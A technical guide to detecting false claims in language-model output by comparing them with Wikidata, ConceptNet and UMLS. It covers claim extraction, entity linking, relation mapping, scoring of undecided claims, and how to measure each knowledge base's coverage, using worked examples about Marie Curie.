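# Checking language-model output against structured knowledge bases: Wikidata, ConceptNet and UMLS

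## What it means to check a model's text against a knowledge base

Some of what language models write is false. One way to find the false parts is to compare the text with a structured knowledge base, a collection of facts stored in a fixed format that a program can query. Wikidata, the open database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, holds facts about people, places and works. ConceptNet holds everyday knowledge, such as what people use a knife for, and the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) holds medical concepts and the relations between them. A checking program splits the text into separate statements, looks up the stored facts relevant to each one, and reports whether the statement agrees with those facts.

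Suppose a model, asked about Marie Curie, answers, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. She moved to Paris in 1891 and died in 1935." The answer makes three claims. The *Marie Curie* entry in Literary Bibliography, an online catalogue of publications, has much the same kind of fields as a Wikidata entry and is enough to judge two of the claims.

| Claim | Matching field in the record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
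| Curie's birthplace was Warsaw | Place of birth: Warsaw | Supported |
| Curie died in 1935 | Date of death: 4 July 1934 | Contradicted |
| Curie moved to Paris in 1891 | None | Undecided |

The third claim is true. According to *Which Nobel Laureate Was Born in This House?*, an article in the online chemistry magazine ChemistryViews, she left Warsaw that year and followed her elder sister to Paris. But the record has fields for birth, death, citizenship, family and occupation, and none for a move between cities, so a checker that uses only the record can't confirm or refute the claim.

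### Triples, claims and verdicts

Each filled field in Curie's record is a triple, one fact written as subject, relation, object, such as (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw). Warsaw can in turn be the subject of a triple that places it in Poland, and a knowledge base whose triples link into a network this way is a knowledge graph. Library Carpentry's *Reference*, a glossary for a training course, defines a Wikidata item as a thing or concept with its own identifier (Q42 is the novelist Douglas Adams) and a property as a relation with its own identifier (P31 is "instance of"). A statement attaches a property and a value to an item. It may also include references, and qualifiers that add details such as the year someone received an award.

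A claim is one statement in a model's text that can be true or false by itself. "She died in 1935" needs a name in place of "she" to qualify. *LLMpedia* (2026), a study of encyclopaedia articles generated by a language model, requires each extracted claim to express a single relationship, name its subject, and be verifiable in a reference encyclopaedia. These requirements exclude opinions and hedged remarks.

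Each claim then gets one of three verdicts: supported if the knowledge base confirms it, contradicted if the knowledge base conflicts with it, and undecided if the knowledge base does not settle it. *Beyond Questions* (2026) uses the same three verdicts, under other names, to test triples drawn from language models, and requires the undecided verdict whenever some evidence supports a triple and some contradicts it.

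A stored value contradicts a claimed one only if the two can't both be true. People die once, so a recorded death in 1934 rules out a claimed death in 1935. But Curie's record lists three countries of citizenship (France, Poland and the Russian Empire), and none of them contradicts the others. Under the open-world assumption, a fact missing from the knowledge base is unknown, not false, so a missing value doesn't contradict any claim.

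In this method, a hallucination is a false factual claim made by a language model, but other definitions are in use. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), defines it as fluent text that is either inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence, which could include Curie's move to Paris. *HalluLens*, a benchmark from Meta (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), defines it as output that is inconsistent with the training data or the input. For example, a model with training data up to September 2023 might name Tokyo 2021 as the latest Summer Olympics. That answer has been false since the Paris Games of 2024, but *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with what the model learned. The distinction matters for repairs, since a model that invents things should learn to abstain, while a model with stale information needs newer facts. A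 knowledge base cannot make this distinction, because an up-to-date one will contradict the Tokyo answer without showing why the model got it wrong.

### From text to score

Automated fact-checking usually has three stages, which *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) lists as claim detection, evidence retrieval and claim verification. Using a knowledge base adds a middle step, matching names in the text to the right entries, and a final step, combining many verdicts into one score. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents FAITH, a checker for medical answers that is built on UMLS and carries out all of these steps.

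FAITH first uses a language model, GPT-4o, to pick out the medical terms in an answer and the relations between them, which gives claims such as "dry cough is a symptom of bronchiectasis". It then links each term to an entry in the graph. A plain text match can fail on a spelling difference, such as "haemoptysis" (coughing up blood) in the answer and "Hemoptysis" in the graph, but UMLS lists both spellings under one concept identifier. If a term has no match, FAITH labels the claim "unverifiable" and leaves it out of the score.

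For each remaining claim, the program fetches an evidence path, a chain of stored facts that connects the two things the claim is about. It converts the path into a number between −1 and 1, where positive values indicate agreement with established medical knowledge and negative values indicate conflict. The answer's score is the average over its claims. Many other checkers instead assign each claim one of the three verdicts and count the verdicts.

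Scoring an answer requires a decision about how to treat undecided claims. If *s*, *c* and *u* are the numbers of supported, contradicted and undecided claims, the share of settled claims that are right is *s*/(*s* + *c*), and the coverage, or the share of all claims that the knowledge base can settle, is (*s* + *c*)/(*s* + *c* + *u*). The answer about Curie scores one half on the first measure, with a coverage of two thirds. Counting undecided claims as false would lower its score to one third and penalise the model for a true statement. Dropping them without reporting coverage would hide that a third of the answer went unchecked. *LLMpedia* reports the true, false and unverifiable rates separately. The unverifiable rate varies enough to matter, as Wikipedia could not settle 13.3% of the claims in the paper's model-written articles and 19.1% of those in Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopaedia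 from the company xAI.

### Truth and faithfulness

Checking a claim against the world differs from checking it against a document that the user supplied. An output is faithful if it agrees with the document, whether or not the document is right. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which the prompt says Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998. The answer is true but unfaithful. For a summary of a contract or a patient's notes, users normally want faithfulness. Checking against a knowledge base instead tests whether the claim is true.

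Faithfulness and factual correctness are easy to confuse in practice, and *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of confusing them. The paper defines both standards relative to a short reference answer. Under faithfulness, a model's answer is a hallucination if it contains at least one claim that the reference does not support. Under factual correctness, it is a hallucination only if it contains a claim that contradicts the reference or a specific claim that is false. The standards give different results when a model answers correctly and then adds a true claim that the reference does not support, such as naming Jane Austen as the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and mentioning when she finished the manuscript.

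The team collected 900 answers from three small open models to 300 questions, and a human annotator labelled each answer for factual correctness. Several language models then judged the same answers. When the instructions were written in terms of faithfulness, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 Mistral-7B answers that the annotator had accepted as correct. When the instructions separated "missing from the reference" from "contradicted", it flagged 40. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 28 of those answers under the first instructions and 24 under the second, so the two models evidently understood the first instructions differently.

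The references discussed so far are a few words long. A knowledge base is much larger but still incomplete, so a checker that treats a claim as false because the knowledge base doesn't contain it will raise the same kind of false alarm.

### Graphs without an outside knowledge base

Some knowledge-graph methods build the graph from the model's own output, without consulting a stored collection of facts. *GraphEval* (Sansford, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), a framework from Amazon, uses a language model to convert an output into triples. It then passes each triple, together with the document in the prompt, to a natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. If the estimated probability of an inconsistency exceeds 0.5 for any triple, GraphEval flags the whole output and returns that triple.

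On three sets of news summaries with human labels, splitting the output into triples raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent summaries) by 6.2 points over giving the same NLI models the whole text. The gain nearly vanished on the set where summaries averaged 18 words, presumably because such short texts have little to split. The team acknowledges that converting text into triples can lose information, and explicitly leaves world knowledge out of scope. If the document in the prompt gave 1935 as the year of Curie's death, GraphEval would probably accept the same false date in the output because it matches the document.

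*FactSelfCheck* (Sawczyn, Binkowski et al., 2025) also does without the document. It repeats the request to the model to get several extra answers, assuming that facts tend to recur across answers while inventions vary. In the simplest version, a triple's hallucination score is one minus the share of extra answers that contain it, so a triple found in two of ten scores 0.8. Another version has a language model decide whether each extra answer supports the triple.

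On biographies written by GPT-3, the second version reached 93.4 out of 100 for area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the scores separate false facts from true ones. SelfCheckGPT, an earlier method that scores whole sentences, reached 86.2, and random scores reached 65.8. GPT-4o produced the labels for this test by comparing each fact with the subject's Wikipedia biography. The method needs no reference source at run time, so it can be used on topics that no knowledge base covers. However, it can miss an error that the model makes every time. If all the extra answers put Curie's death in 1935, the claim scores zero and passes, although checking her record in a knowledge base would reveal the error.

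### What a structured source offers and what it gives up

A knowledge base offers a more traceable record than a web search or another model's opinion. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, quote an early requirement that Wikibase, the software behind Wikidata, "will not be about the truth, but about statements and their references". A supported verdict therefore means that the claim agrees with something somebody recorded, and the references allow a reader to judge how good the source was. Some statements have no references. In an example from the documentation of qwikidata, a programming library for reading Wikidata, the statement that Douglas Adams studied at St John's College has two references, while the one for Brentwood School has none.

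The other advantage is repeatability. A query to a fixed release of a knowledge base, such as the 2025AA edition of UMLS that Zhou and colleagues used, returns the same facts each time, so anyone who doubts a verdict can rerun the query. Search results change as pages and rankings change, and a model's judgement can change with the wording of its instructions, as GPT-5.4's did. However, only the lookup is repeatable in this way. In most systems a language model still extracts the claims, and it can extract them incorrectly before any query runs.

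Structured records hold less nuance than free text and cover far fewer subjects. According to ChemistryViews, Curie went to Paris because a woman could not continue her studies in Warsaw at the time. A triple can record the move and a qualifier can record the year, but the reason fits badly into either. More structure also does not always mean better evidence. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* cites controlled comparisons in which ordinary passage retrieval matched or beat graph methods on questions about a single fact or detail, while graphs helped as questions required more linked facts. Programs extract the graphs it describes from text, so the result applies only partly to curated collections like Wikidata. Some recent checkers use both kinds of source. *Multi-Sourced, Multi-Agent Evidence Retrieval for Fact-Checking* (2026) has a language model gather evidence from a knowledge graph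 and from the web before it judges a claim.

Checking facts against a network of stored facts predates today's language models. Ciampaglia, Shiralkar and colleagues (2015), in *Computational fact checking from knowledge networks*, scored simple statements such as "Rome is the capital of Italy" by how closely a graph drawn from Wikipedia's infoboxes connected the subject to the object. They left dates out of the graph, so their method could not have caught the error about Curie's death. Shiralkar, Flammini and colleagues (2017), in *Finding Streams in Knowledge Graphs to Support Fact Checking*, refined how such connections were weighed but still checked one finished triple at a time. Language models produce free text rather than triples, so Zhou and colleagues consider the early methods not directly applicable to their output. *LogosKG* (2026) lists the systems that have since linked ordinary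 sentences to stored facts, from FactKG in 2023 and ClaimVer in 2024 to GraphCheck, GraphFC and others in 2025. FAITH, from November 2025, takes the unedited answers of five language models as input.

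## Choosing the knowledge base

A checker can settle a claim only if its knowledge base contains the relevant facts. UMLS, for example, is no help in checking when Marie Curie died.

Wikidata, ConceptNet and UMLS also differ in what an entry represents, which determines much of what a checker can do with each. A Wikidata entry represents a particular thing or class of things, a ConceptNet entry represents a word or phrase, and a UMLS entry represents a medical concept that may have dozens of names.

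### Wikidata

Wikidata's statement that Douglas Adams studied at St John's College has the property P69 ("educated at"), the item for the college as its value, and qualifiers that give the years, 1971 to 1974. A checker that ignores the qualifiers would accept "Adams was a student at St John's in 1980", because the subject, relation and object all match.

Each statement also has a rank: preferred, normal or deprecated. Editors mark a value as preferred when it is the best current one, such as a city's latest population count. They mark a value as deprecated when they know it is wrong but want to keep it on record, often because a well-known source contains the mistake. A program that ignores rank can therefore count a known error as support for a false claim. For *FactNet*, which links Wikidata's statements to passages in Wikipedia, Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026) removed deprecated statements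 before building a test from the data.

The same team counted 1.7 billion statements and about 12,100 properties in Wikidata's dumps (downloadable copies of the whole database) of 1 November 2025. Of the statements, 72% had at least one reference and 36% had at least one qualifier. A few very common properties raised these averages. For the median property, only 41% of statements had a reference and 17% had a qualifier, and for a tenth of properties, 12% of statements or fewer had a reference. A reference also doesn't guarantee quality, since one common kind records only that somebody copied the value from a Wikipedia edition.

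Wikidata has fewer relations that are useful for checking than its number of properties suggests. Eighteen properties, including "instance of" and "sex or gender", each have at least ten million facts that FactNet could match to Wikipedia text, but fewer than one property in ten has at least 10,000. Many of the rare properties hold catalogue numbers or technical specifications, which language models seldom mention.

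Wikidata's content is under CC0, a public domain dedication that lets anyone reuse it without conditions. Volunteers edit it continuously, and a program can query the live version through a public service or work from a dump, which is a downloadable snapshot. The live version includes new facts, such as election results, sooner, but a dump is better for tests that others may want to repeat.

### How evenly Wikidata covers the world

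Shen and colleagues also measured which subjects are most common in the data. Their figures cover only the facts their program found in Wikipedia, about 68% of the total. People, places and organisations are the subjects of 58% of these facts. Among the people whose sex or gender Wikidata records, 77% are male and 22% female. Among subjects with map coordinates, Europe and North America account for 52%, East Asia for 17% and sub-Saharan Africa for 5%.

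The Wikipedia passages are also unevenly distributed across languages, whereas a Wikidata statement is the same in every language. English supplied 17.6% of the passages, and the 151 smallest Wikipedias together supplied 2.9%. The paper's main text gives the share of the top five languages as 63.4%, but the figures in its table of languages add up to 43.9%.

These figures are shares of stored facts and don't measure coverage. A claim about a woman with a full entry is as easy to check as one about a man with a full entry. The skew matters when a model writes about people and places with thin entries or none, because the checker leaves more of the claims undecided. A checker may find few errors in answers about Malian politicians because it had little to compare the answers with.

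The project's audit shows how hard it is to match a stored fact with ordinary prose, even when a program has the exact value to search for. For each statement, the program searched the subject's Wikipedia page for the stored value, as a link to the right item, an infobox field, or a matching date or number. Annotators judged 4,200 of the matches and found that the passage supported the statement in 92.1% of them. Matches through links were right 97.3% of the time, while the least reliable kind, those found in an article's opening, were right 80.8% of the time. The program found a match for 79% of facts in languages with at least 100,000 articles, but for only 36% in those with fewer than 10,000.

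Annotators then read the Wikipedia page in 500 cases where the page existed but the program had found no match. They found the fact in 24% of them. The program had missed nearly half of these facts because they were paraphrased, and 29% because they appeared outside the sections it searched. In the other 76% of cases, the article did not state the fact, so Wikidata contains a good deal that the corresponding Wikipedia page does not.

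The annotators judged whether a passage expressed a statement, not whether the statement was true, so the audit does not give an error rate for Wikidata. Agreement between the two sites is not independent confirmation either, because some infoboxes take their values from Wikidata. Shen and colleagues recommend using only full sentences where independence matters.

Wikidata also contains facts that conflict with each other. The project flagged 2.7% of facts as possible conflicts. In a check of 500 flags, 74% were genuine conflicts, such as two incompatible birth dates for one person. Another 19% were differences in precision, with a year in one place and a full date in the other. A checker that treats these differences as contradictions will produce false alarms.

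### ConceptNet

*ConceptNet 5.5*, by Speer, Chin and Havasi, describes ConceptNet as a graph that connects words and phrases with labelled edges. In other collections, these edges are called triples. The project's home page, *An open, multilingual knowledge graph*, lists the edge (example, UsedFor, explain) with a weight of 1.0. The edge means that people use examples to explain things. Its weight expresses how strongly the sources support it and is not a probability, so 1.0 does not mean that the edge is certain to be true.

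Because ConceptNet's entries are words, one entry can cover several meanings. An edge from "bat" might concern the animal or the sports equipment. Version 5.7 added labels for word senses where a source supplied them, but the lead developer, Speer (2021), acknowledges in the release notes that much of the data still consists of ambiguous words. Edges also lose context. A dictionary can explain that a word is an offensive term for something, but ConceptNet keeps only a link between the two words. The next version filtered out many such links, along with more of the bad answers from crowdsourcing.

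Published sizes for ConceptNet vary. *OpenGloss* (2025), a paper about a machine-written dictionary, gives 21 million edges and 8 million entries, 1.5 million of them English, which matches the 2017 release. Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, lists 34,074,917 edges, and PyKEEN, a programming library, lists 28.4 million entries and 50 types of relation for version 5.7. The larger counts include links to outside web pages, which don't help to check a claim. Researchers trim the graph before using it. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) keeps only English edges, drops the outside links and the relations from DBpedia, and limits very common words to their 64 best neighbours so that "man" doesn't appear in every result.

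ConceptNet has had little maintenance for years. Version 5.7 came out in April 2019 and 5.8 in May 2020, but a change in the English Wiktionary's formatting prevented 5.8 from updating the entries taken from that site. In April 2021 Speer left Luminoso, the company that had developed ConceptNet, and wrote that the project would continue elsewhere. GitHub, which hosts the code under the name commonsense, lists the main repository as last updated in January 2023. The September 2026 paper on atomic propositions still used version 5.7.

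ConceptNet also has a public API (an address to which programs can send queries), and in 2019 the website and API together received over 250,000 queries a day. A checker should not depend on the API now, even if a test query succeeds, because the code has had so little recent work that an outage might not be repaired promptly. Downloading the 5.7 file and querying it locally avoids this risk and keeps the version from changing. The licence, CC BY-SA 4.0, allows this as long as users credit the project and share adapted versions on the same terms.

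Age does less harm in ConceptNet than it would in Wikidata, because much everyday knowledge, such as what a knife is used for, has not changed since 2019, although some has, such as how people pay for lunch. ConceptNet also has few replacements. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) observes that commercially successful knowledge graphs, such as Google's, have concentrated on real-world entities and avoided everyday knowledge. Cyc, a commonsense project that began in 1984, continues, but the paper still finds a lack of large collections of everyday knowledge.

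### UMLS

UMLS groups names from many medical vocabularies into concepts. Concept C0019079, for example, includes "haemoptysis", "hemoptysis" and "coughing up blood". Its semantic type, a broad category, is "Sign or Symptom". Some relations only mark one concept as broader or narrower than another, while others are more specific, such as those linking a drug to a disease it may treat. Each relation keeps the name of the vocabulary that supplied it, so a reader can trace a verdict to its source.

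A separate part of UMLS, the Semantic Network, contains relations between semantic types, for instance that drugs treat diseases. Such a relation means only that the combination makes sense. A checker that took it as evidence would support the claim that insulin treats migraine.

The National Library of Medicine's *UMLS 2026AA Release Available* (2026) reports about 3.53 million concepts and 18.06 million distinct names from 195 source vocabularies in the release of 4 May 2026. Translations count as separate sources, so the number of independent medical authorities is well below 195. All five sources new to the release were translations, including the Arabic and Czech editions of LOINC, a coding system for laboratory tests. In the 2025AA release, 61.2% of names were in English and 11.4% were in Spanish, the next most common language, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Statistics*.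 Concepts are not tied to a language, but a checker has far fewer names to match against when answers are in Czech than when they are in English.

The National Library of Medicine releases a new version of the UMLS twice a year. Its archived fact sheet, *UMLS Metathesaurus*, lists the months as May and November, but the library did not announce the second release of 2025 until 22 December. Anyone starting a project at the end of 2026 should look for 2026AB before settling on 2026AA.

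Access to UMLS requires a free licence and a free account, and some vocabularies carry further restrictions. Users can avoid these restrictions by downloading a subset that contains only vocabularies under the standard terms. The full release takes about 35 GB of disk space, and there is also an API. The ready-made subsets need no installation, but since late 2024 they have included obsolete content, which a checker should filter out.

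New releases can also drop material. The 2026AA release drops the hierarchy of HCPCS, a set of American billing codes for medical services. A claim that relied on that hierarchy would go from supported to undecided, although nothing in medicine had changed. The library publishes files of dropped concepts and relations going back to 2004, which help to explain such cases.

### What each one can settle

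| | Wikidata | ConceptNet | UMLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| An entry stands for | A thing or class of things | A word or phrase | A medical concept |
| Attached to each fact | Qualifiers, references, rank | Weight, source | Source vocabulary |
| Size | 1.7 billion statements, 12,100 properties | About 34 million edges, including outside links | 3.53 million concepts, 18.06 million names |
| Updates | Continuous | Last release May 2020 | Twice a year |
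| Licence | CC0 | CC BY-SA 4.0 | Free licence and account, with extra terms for some vocabularies |
| Access | Query service, API, dumps | API (don't rely on it), download | API, download |
| Suitable claims | Dates, places, offices, works, family | Typical uses, parts and locations | Medical synonyms, drug classes, symptoms, treatments |

Wikidata is the best of the three at refuting claims, because many of its properties, like date of death, have one right value. Medical relations rarely do. A drug may treat several diseases, so if UMLS does not link it to migraine, the open-world assumption leaves the claim that it treats migraine undecided. UMLS can refute a treatment claim when one of its vocabularies lists the disease as a reason not to give the drug, but only some drug-disease pairs have such an entry. ConceptNet has a few negative relations that can refute claims, but otherwise it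 can only support them.

None of the three knowledge bases can be used to check an opinion, such as whether Curie was the greatest physicist of her time. They can help with some claims about causes. Wikidata has a property for a person's cause of death, UMLS links some infections to the organisms behind them, and ConceptNet has a relation called Causes. But judging an explanation of a single event, such as the claim that a company failed because it expanded too quickly, requires someone to weigh evidence that doesn't fit into a triple.

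Of the three, only Wikidata records events such as resignations, and its coverage of recent ones depends on the version used. A resignation this morning may be in the live version by the afternoon, but it won't be in last month's dump. None of the three will ever cover a claim about a particular patient, such as "your cough began after you changed medication". That claim can only be checked against the patient's notes, so the right test is whether the output is faithful to them.

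### DBpedia, YAGO and PrimeKG

DBpedia and YAGO overlap heavily with Wikidata. DBpedia extracts its facts from Wikipedia, mainly from infoboxes, so it is convenient for checking claims against what Wikipedia's readers see. Recent versions of YAGO take their facts from Wikidata, arrange them under a tidier set of classes and drop facts that break certain rules, such as a second birth date for the same person. This makes contradictions easier to interpret but leaves a smaller collection. Adding YAGO to a checker that already uses Wikidata should add little coverage, because most of the facts are the same.

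PrimeKG is an alternative to UMLS for checking claims about diseases and drugs. Researchers at Harvard published it in 2023, combining 20 sources into a graph of about 17,000 diseases and 4 million relations. Its relations include approved uses of drugs, off-label uses and contraindications (conditions in which a patient should not take a drug), so it can refute some treatment claims as well as support them. But it has far fewer concepts and names than UMLS, and anyone who needs current drug information would have to check when their copy was last rebuilt.

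### Measuring coverage on real output

A small manual test takes a day or two and is a better way to choose a knowledge base for a project than comparing sizes, because most of Wikidata's 1.7 billion statements, for example, are irrelevant to any one model's answers.

1. Collect real answers from the tested model, split them into claims, and draw 100 claims at random. Take no more than one or two from any answer, or a single long biography could dominate the sample.
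2. Sort the claims by type before looking anything up.
3. Search each candidate knowledge base for each claim, trying synonyms and related properties. Record whether it supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it undecided, and keep the entry that decided the matter.
4. For undecided claims, record the reason: no entry for the subject, no suitable relation, or a relation with no value filled in.
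5. Work out coverage for each type and each candidate, and then for combinations of candidates.

Suppose a health website runs this test on its chatbot. All the numbers below are invented. Each cell shows how many claims a source can confirm or refute.

| Type of claim | Claims | Wikidata | UMLS | ConceptNet | Wikidata and UMLS together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names and classes of diseases and drugs | 25 | 17 | 23 | 6 | 24 |
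| Symptoms and treatments | 30 | 9 | 19 | 2 | 21 |
| People, places and dates | 15 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Everyday facts | 10 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Advice, opinions and personal history | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **All** | **100** | **39** | **42** | **15** | **58** |

UMLS and Wikidata look equally good on the totals alone. UMLS settles 19 claims that Wikidata does not, and Wikidata settles 16 that UMLS does not. The standard error of this 3-point gap is about √(19 + 16), or 6 claims, so another sample could easily reverse the order.

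The results for each type of claim are more useful than the totals. UMLS settles twice as many claims about symptoms and treatments as Wikidata does, but none about people or dates. Claims about symptoms and treatments are the most likely to hurt somebody if they are wrong, so if the site can use only one source, it should be UMLS. Using both UMLS and Wikidata raises coverage to 58%. Adding ConceptNet would settle five more claims, all everyday facts, and probably isn't worth the extra noise.

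A sample of 100 claims leaves a wide margin of error. The 95% confidence interval for the combined coverage runs from about 48% to 67%. For people, places and dates, where the sources settle 12 claims out of 15, it runs from 55% to 93%. If one type of claim matters much more than the others, it makes sense to draw another 50 or 100 claims of that type. The reasons recorded for undecided claims also help show whether to try another knowledge base. Another one might contain a missing entry, but none will have a relation for a claim such as "you should rest more".

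Most claims in a sample are usually true, so a knowledge base could do well on the test so far and still be unable to refute false claims. Changing one detail in each claim that the sources supported, to make it false, and looking it up again would show whether it can. Suppose all 58 settled claims were true, and Wikidata and UMLS contradict only 23 of the altered versions: 11 of the 12 about people, places and dates, 7 of the 24 about names and classes, 5 of the 21 about symptoms and treatments, and not the one everyday claim. The checker would then settle 58% of true claims but only about 23% of false ones.

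That gap distorts any score based on settled claims. If 10 of every 100 claims the chatbot makes are false, the checker will support about 52 of the 90 true ones and contradict about 2 of the 10 false ones. The error rate among settled claims is then roughly 4%, less than half the real rate. Testing altered claims before choosing a source shows how large this effect is. The results may favour a smaller collection that can refute claims over a larger one that can only confirm them.

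Coverage measured by hand is also an upper limit on what an automatic checker can get right. A person who knows that "coughing up blood" means haemoptysis will find the entry, but a program may not. If the site's program found the right facts for four fifths of the 58 claims, it would settle about 46 of them correctly.

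## Extracting claims and linking them to entries

Before looking anything up, a program must split the text into claims, match each name to an entry, and match each relation to one that the knowledge base uses. A mistake in any of these steps leads the program to the wrong fact or to none.

Suppose a model writes, "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw, won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1903." Curie won the chemistry prize in 1911, and her 1903 prize was in physics, according to NobelPrize.org. A program can easily miss the error because every part of the sentence is close to something true.

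### Splitting text into claims

An extractor should split the sentence "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw, won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1903" into two claims, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" and "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1903". If the next sentence were "She shared it with her husband", the extractor would also have to replace "she" with Curie and "it" with the prize.

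Most recent claim extractors prompt a language model. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a Microsoft Research system that handles each sentence in three stages. The model first removes anything unverifiable. It then looks for ambiguity, such as the three unclear references in "They will update the policy next year", and judges whether readers with the context would agree on one meaning. Finally, it writes standalone claims and puts any words it inferred from the context in brackets. If it can't resolve an ambiguity, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including the clear parts. This avoids guessing, but a checker that works this way should report how many sentences it dropped, because it hasn't checked them.

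The two researchers compared Claimify with three other extractors on 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot. They split each sentence into small pieces of information and measured how many of the verifiable pieces each extractor captured and how many of the unverifiable ones it left out.

| Extractor | Claims | Claims that follow from the text | Verifiable pieces captured | Unverifiable pieces left out |
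|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |

VeriScore's claims almost always follow from the text, but it misses 44% of what a checker could have verified. DnD misses little, but it extracts a lot of opinion and advice, and about one in nine of its claims doesn't follow from the text. GPT-4o did both the extraction and the grading in this test. The researchers checked 80 claims themselves for whether they followed from the text, and disagreed with GPT-4o on five.

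A claim can also be faithful and still lack context it needs. From a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, an extractor might produce "John Smith supports government regulations". If Smith opposes healthcare regulation, a checker could find evidence of that and reject the claim, although the original sentence was true. To measure the problem, Metropolitansky and Larson had the model write a fuller version of each claim, searched the web for evidence on both versions, and compared the verdicts. With Google search, the verdict changed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims and 13.0% of DnD's.

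Splitting too finely, on the other hand, can hide errors. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that splitting has no natural end, since a claim about California's ban on plastic bags also contains the claim that California exists. In the Curie example, an extractor that splits too finely might produce "Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry" and "Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1903". Both are true, so the checker would miss the original error. To prevent this, the extractor has to keep the prize and its year in the same claim.

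A checker that uses suitable units can catch single wrong details. In the TU Wien thesis *Offene Informationsextraktion zur Faktenprüfung großer Sprachmodelle*, Osmanaj (2025) used a language model to extract triples from biomedical answers with planted errors, some as small as a changed number, and compared them with triples from reference texts. With the best prompt, the method caught 88% of the errors (sensitivity) and passed 81% of the correct triples (specificity). The thesis tests faithfulness to a document, so it shows how well extraction can work but doesn't cover linking to a knowledge base.

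### Linking names to entries

In Wikidata, "Marie Curie" should lead to item Q7186, "Warsaw" to Q270 and "the Nobel Prize in Chemistry" to Q44585. Stored alternative names help with this matching. Literary Bibliography lists "M. Curie" and "Maria Skłodowska", among others, so a program can find her under her birth name. "Curie" alone is harder to match because it also fits her husband Pierre and her daughter Ève. "Warsaw" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the city in Indiana.

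An entry can also be too general. If the program links the prize to Q7191, the entry for the Nobel Prize as a whole, it will find no match in Curie's record, which lists the specific prizes.

Many linkers first retrieve a list of candidate entries and then choose one. In *Select, Don't Train*, Polat, Daza and colleagues (2026) tested the two steps separately. A search method supplied 16 candidates with short descriptions, and a language model picked one or answered that none fitted. The search methods included BM25, a standard formula that ranks entries by the words they share with the query, and VERBALIZED, a neural network trained for entity linking that can also choose an entry without a language model. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, on English test sets.

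| Type of text or name | VERBALIZED alone | BM25 with GPT-5.4-mini | VERBALIZED with GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 88.2 | 89.1 | 92.3 |
| Rare but distinctive names | 98.2 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| Names shared with something more famous | 66.3 | 74.8 | 83.8 |
| Average of all nine test sets | 82.3 | 86.3 | 88.5 |

Rare names cause little trouble if they are distinctive, but names shared with something better known are hard to link. For these, BM25 ranked the right entry first only 12.3% of the time, but the right entry was among the 16 candidates 84.0% of the time, so it is worth giving the model a long list. Even with the right entry on the list, the model may choose a better-known one. In several news reports about football matches, GPT-5.4-mini chose the country England although the candidates included its national team.

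The model also tends to pick an entry when it should decline. With BM25, the right entry was missing from the list for 9.6% of names, and GPT-5.4-mini declined in fewer than half of these cases. When it declined, it was right about three quarters of the time. Declining wrongly is safer for a checker than linking wrongly, because it leaves the claim undecided instead of producing a verdict about somebody else. The study did not cover names that have no entry at all. Such names matter here because language models sometimes invent people, and a linker may match an invented person to a real namesake.

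A wrong link often produces several contradictions at once. If the program links "Curie" to Pierre in a text about Marie, his birthplace and dates of birth and death will all conflict with the text. When a checker rejects nearly every claim about one person, the link is the first thing to examine.

Using a language model to link every name is slow and expensive. *Leveraging the Power of Large Language Models in Entity Linking* (2025) describes ARTER, a system that leaves easy names to a fast conventional linker and sends only the ambiguous ones to a language model.

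### Matching relations and keeping the year

With the names linked, the program still has to translate "born in" and "won" into Wikidata's properties.

| Words in the sentence | Wikidata entry or property |
|---|---|
| Marie Curie | Q7186 |
| born in | P19, place of birth |
| Warsaw | Q270 |
| won | P166, award received |
| the Nobel Prize in Chemistry | Q44585 |
| in 1903 | P585, point in time (a qualifier on the award) |

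"Won" is easy to map to the wrong Wikidata property. P1411 means "nominated for", and P1346, "winner", links a competition to the person who won it, not the reverse. A query with the wrong property usually returns nothing, so the claim is left undecided, which looks like a gap in the knowledge base. A sudden rise in undecided claims of one type, such as awards, suggests that the mapping is wrong.

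The birthplace claim fits into a plain triple, but the prize claim includes a year, which a plain triple leaves out. The resulting triple, (Marie Curie, award received, Nobel Prize in Chemistry), is in Wikidata, so the wrong year passes the check, as it did with Douglas Adams's time at St John's. Wikidata stores the correct year in a qualifier. *Wikidata in Brief* (Lih, 2018) shows this same statement with the qualifier "point in time" set to 1911.

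Whether a program sees the qualifier depends on how it queries Wikidata. As the query tutorial *Statements with Qualifiers* explains, Wikidata stores each fact in two ways. A direct link, with the prefix wdt, runs from the item straight to the value and bypasses the qualifiers. A longer route goes through a statement node, which holds the value and its qualifiers together. This query takes the longer route:

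```
SELECT ?date WHERE {
  wd:Q7186 p:P166 ?statement .
  ?statement ps:P166 wd:Q44585 ;
             pq:P585 ?date .
}
```

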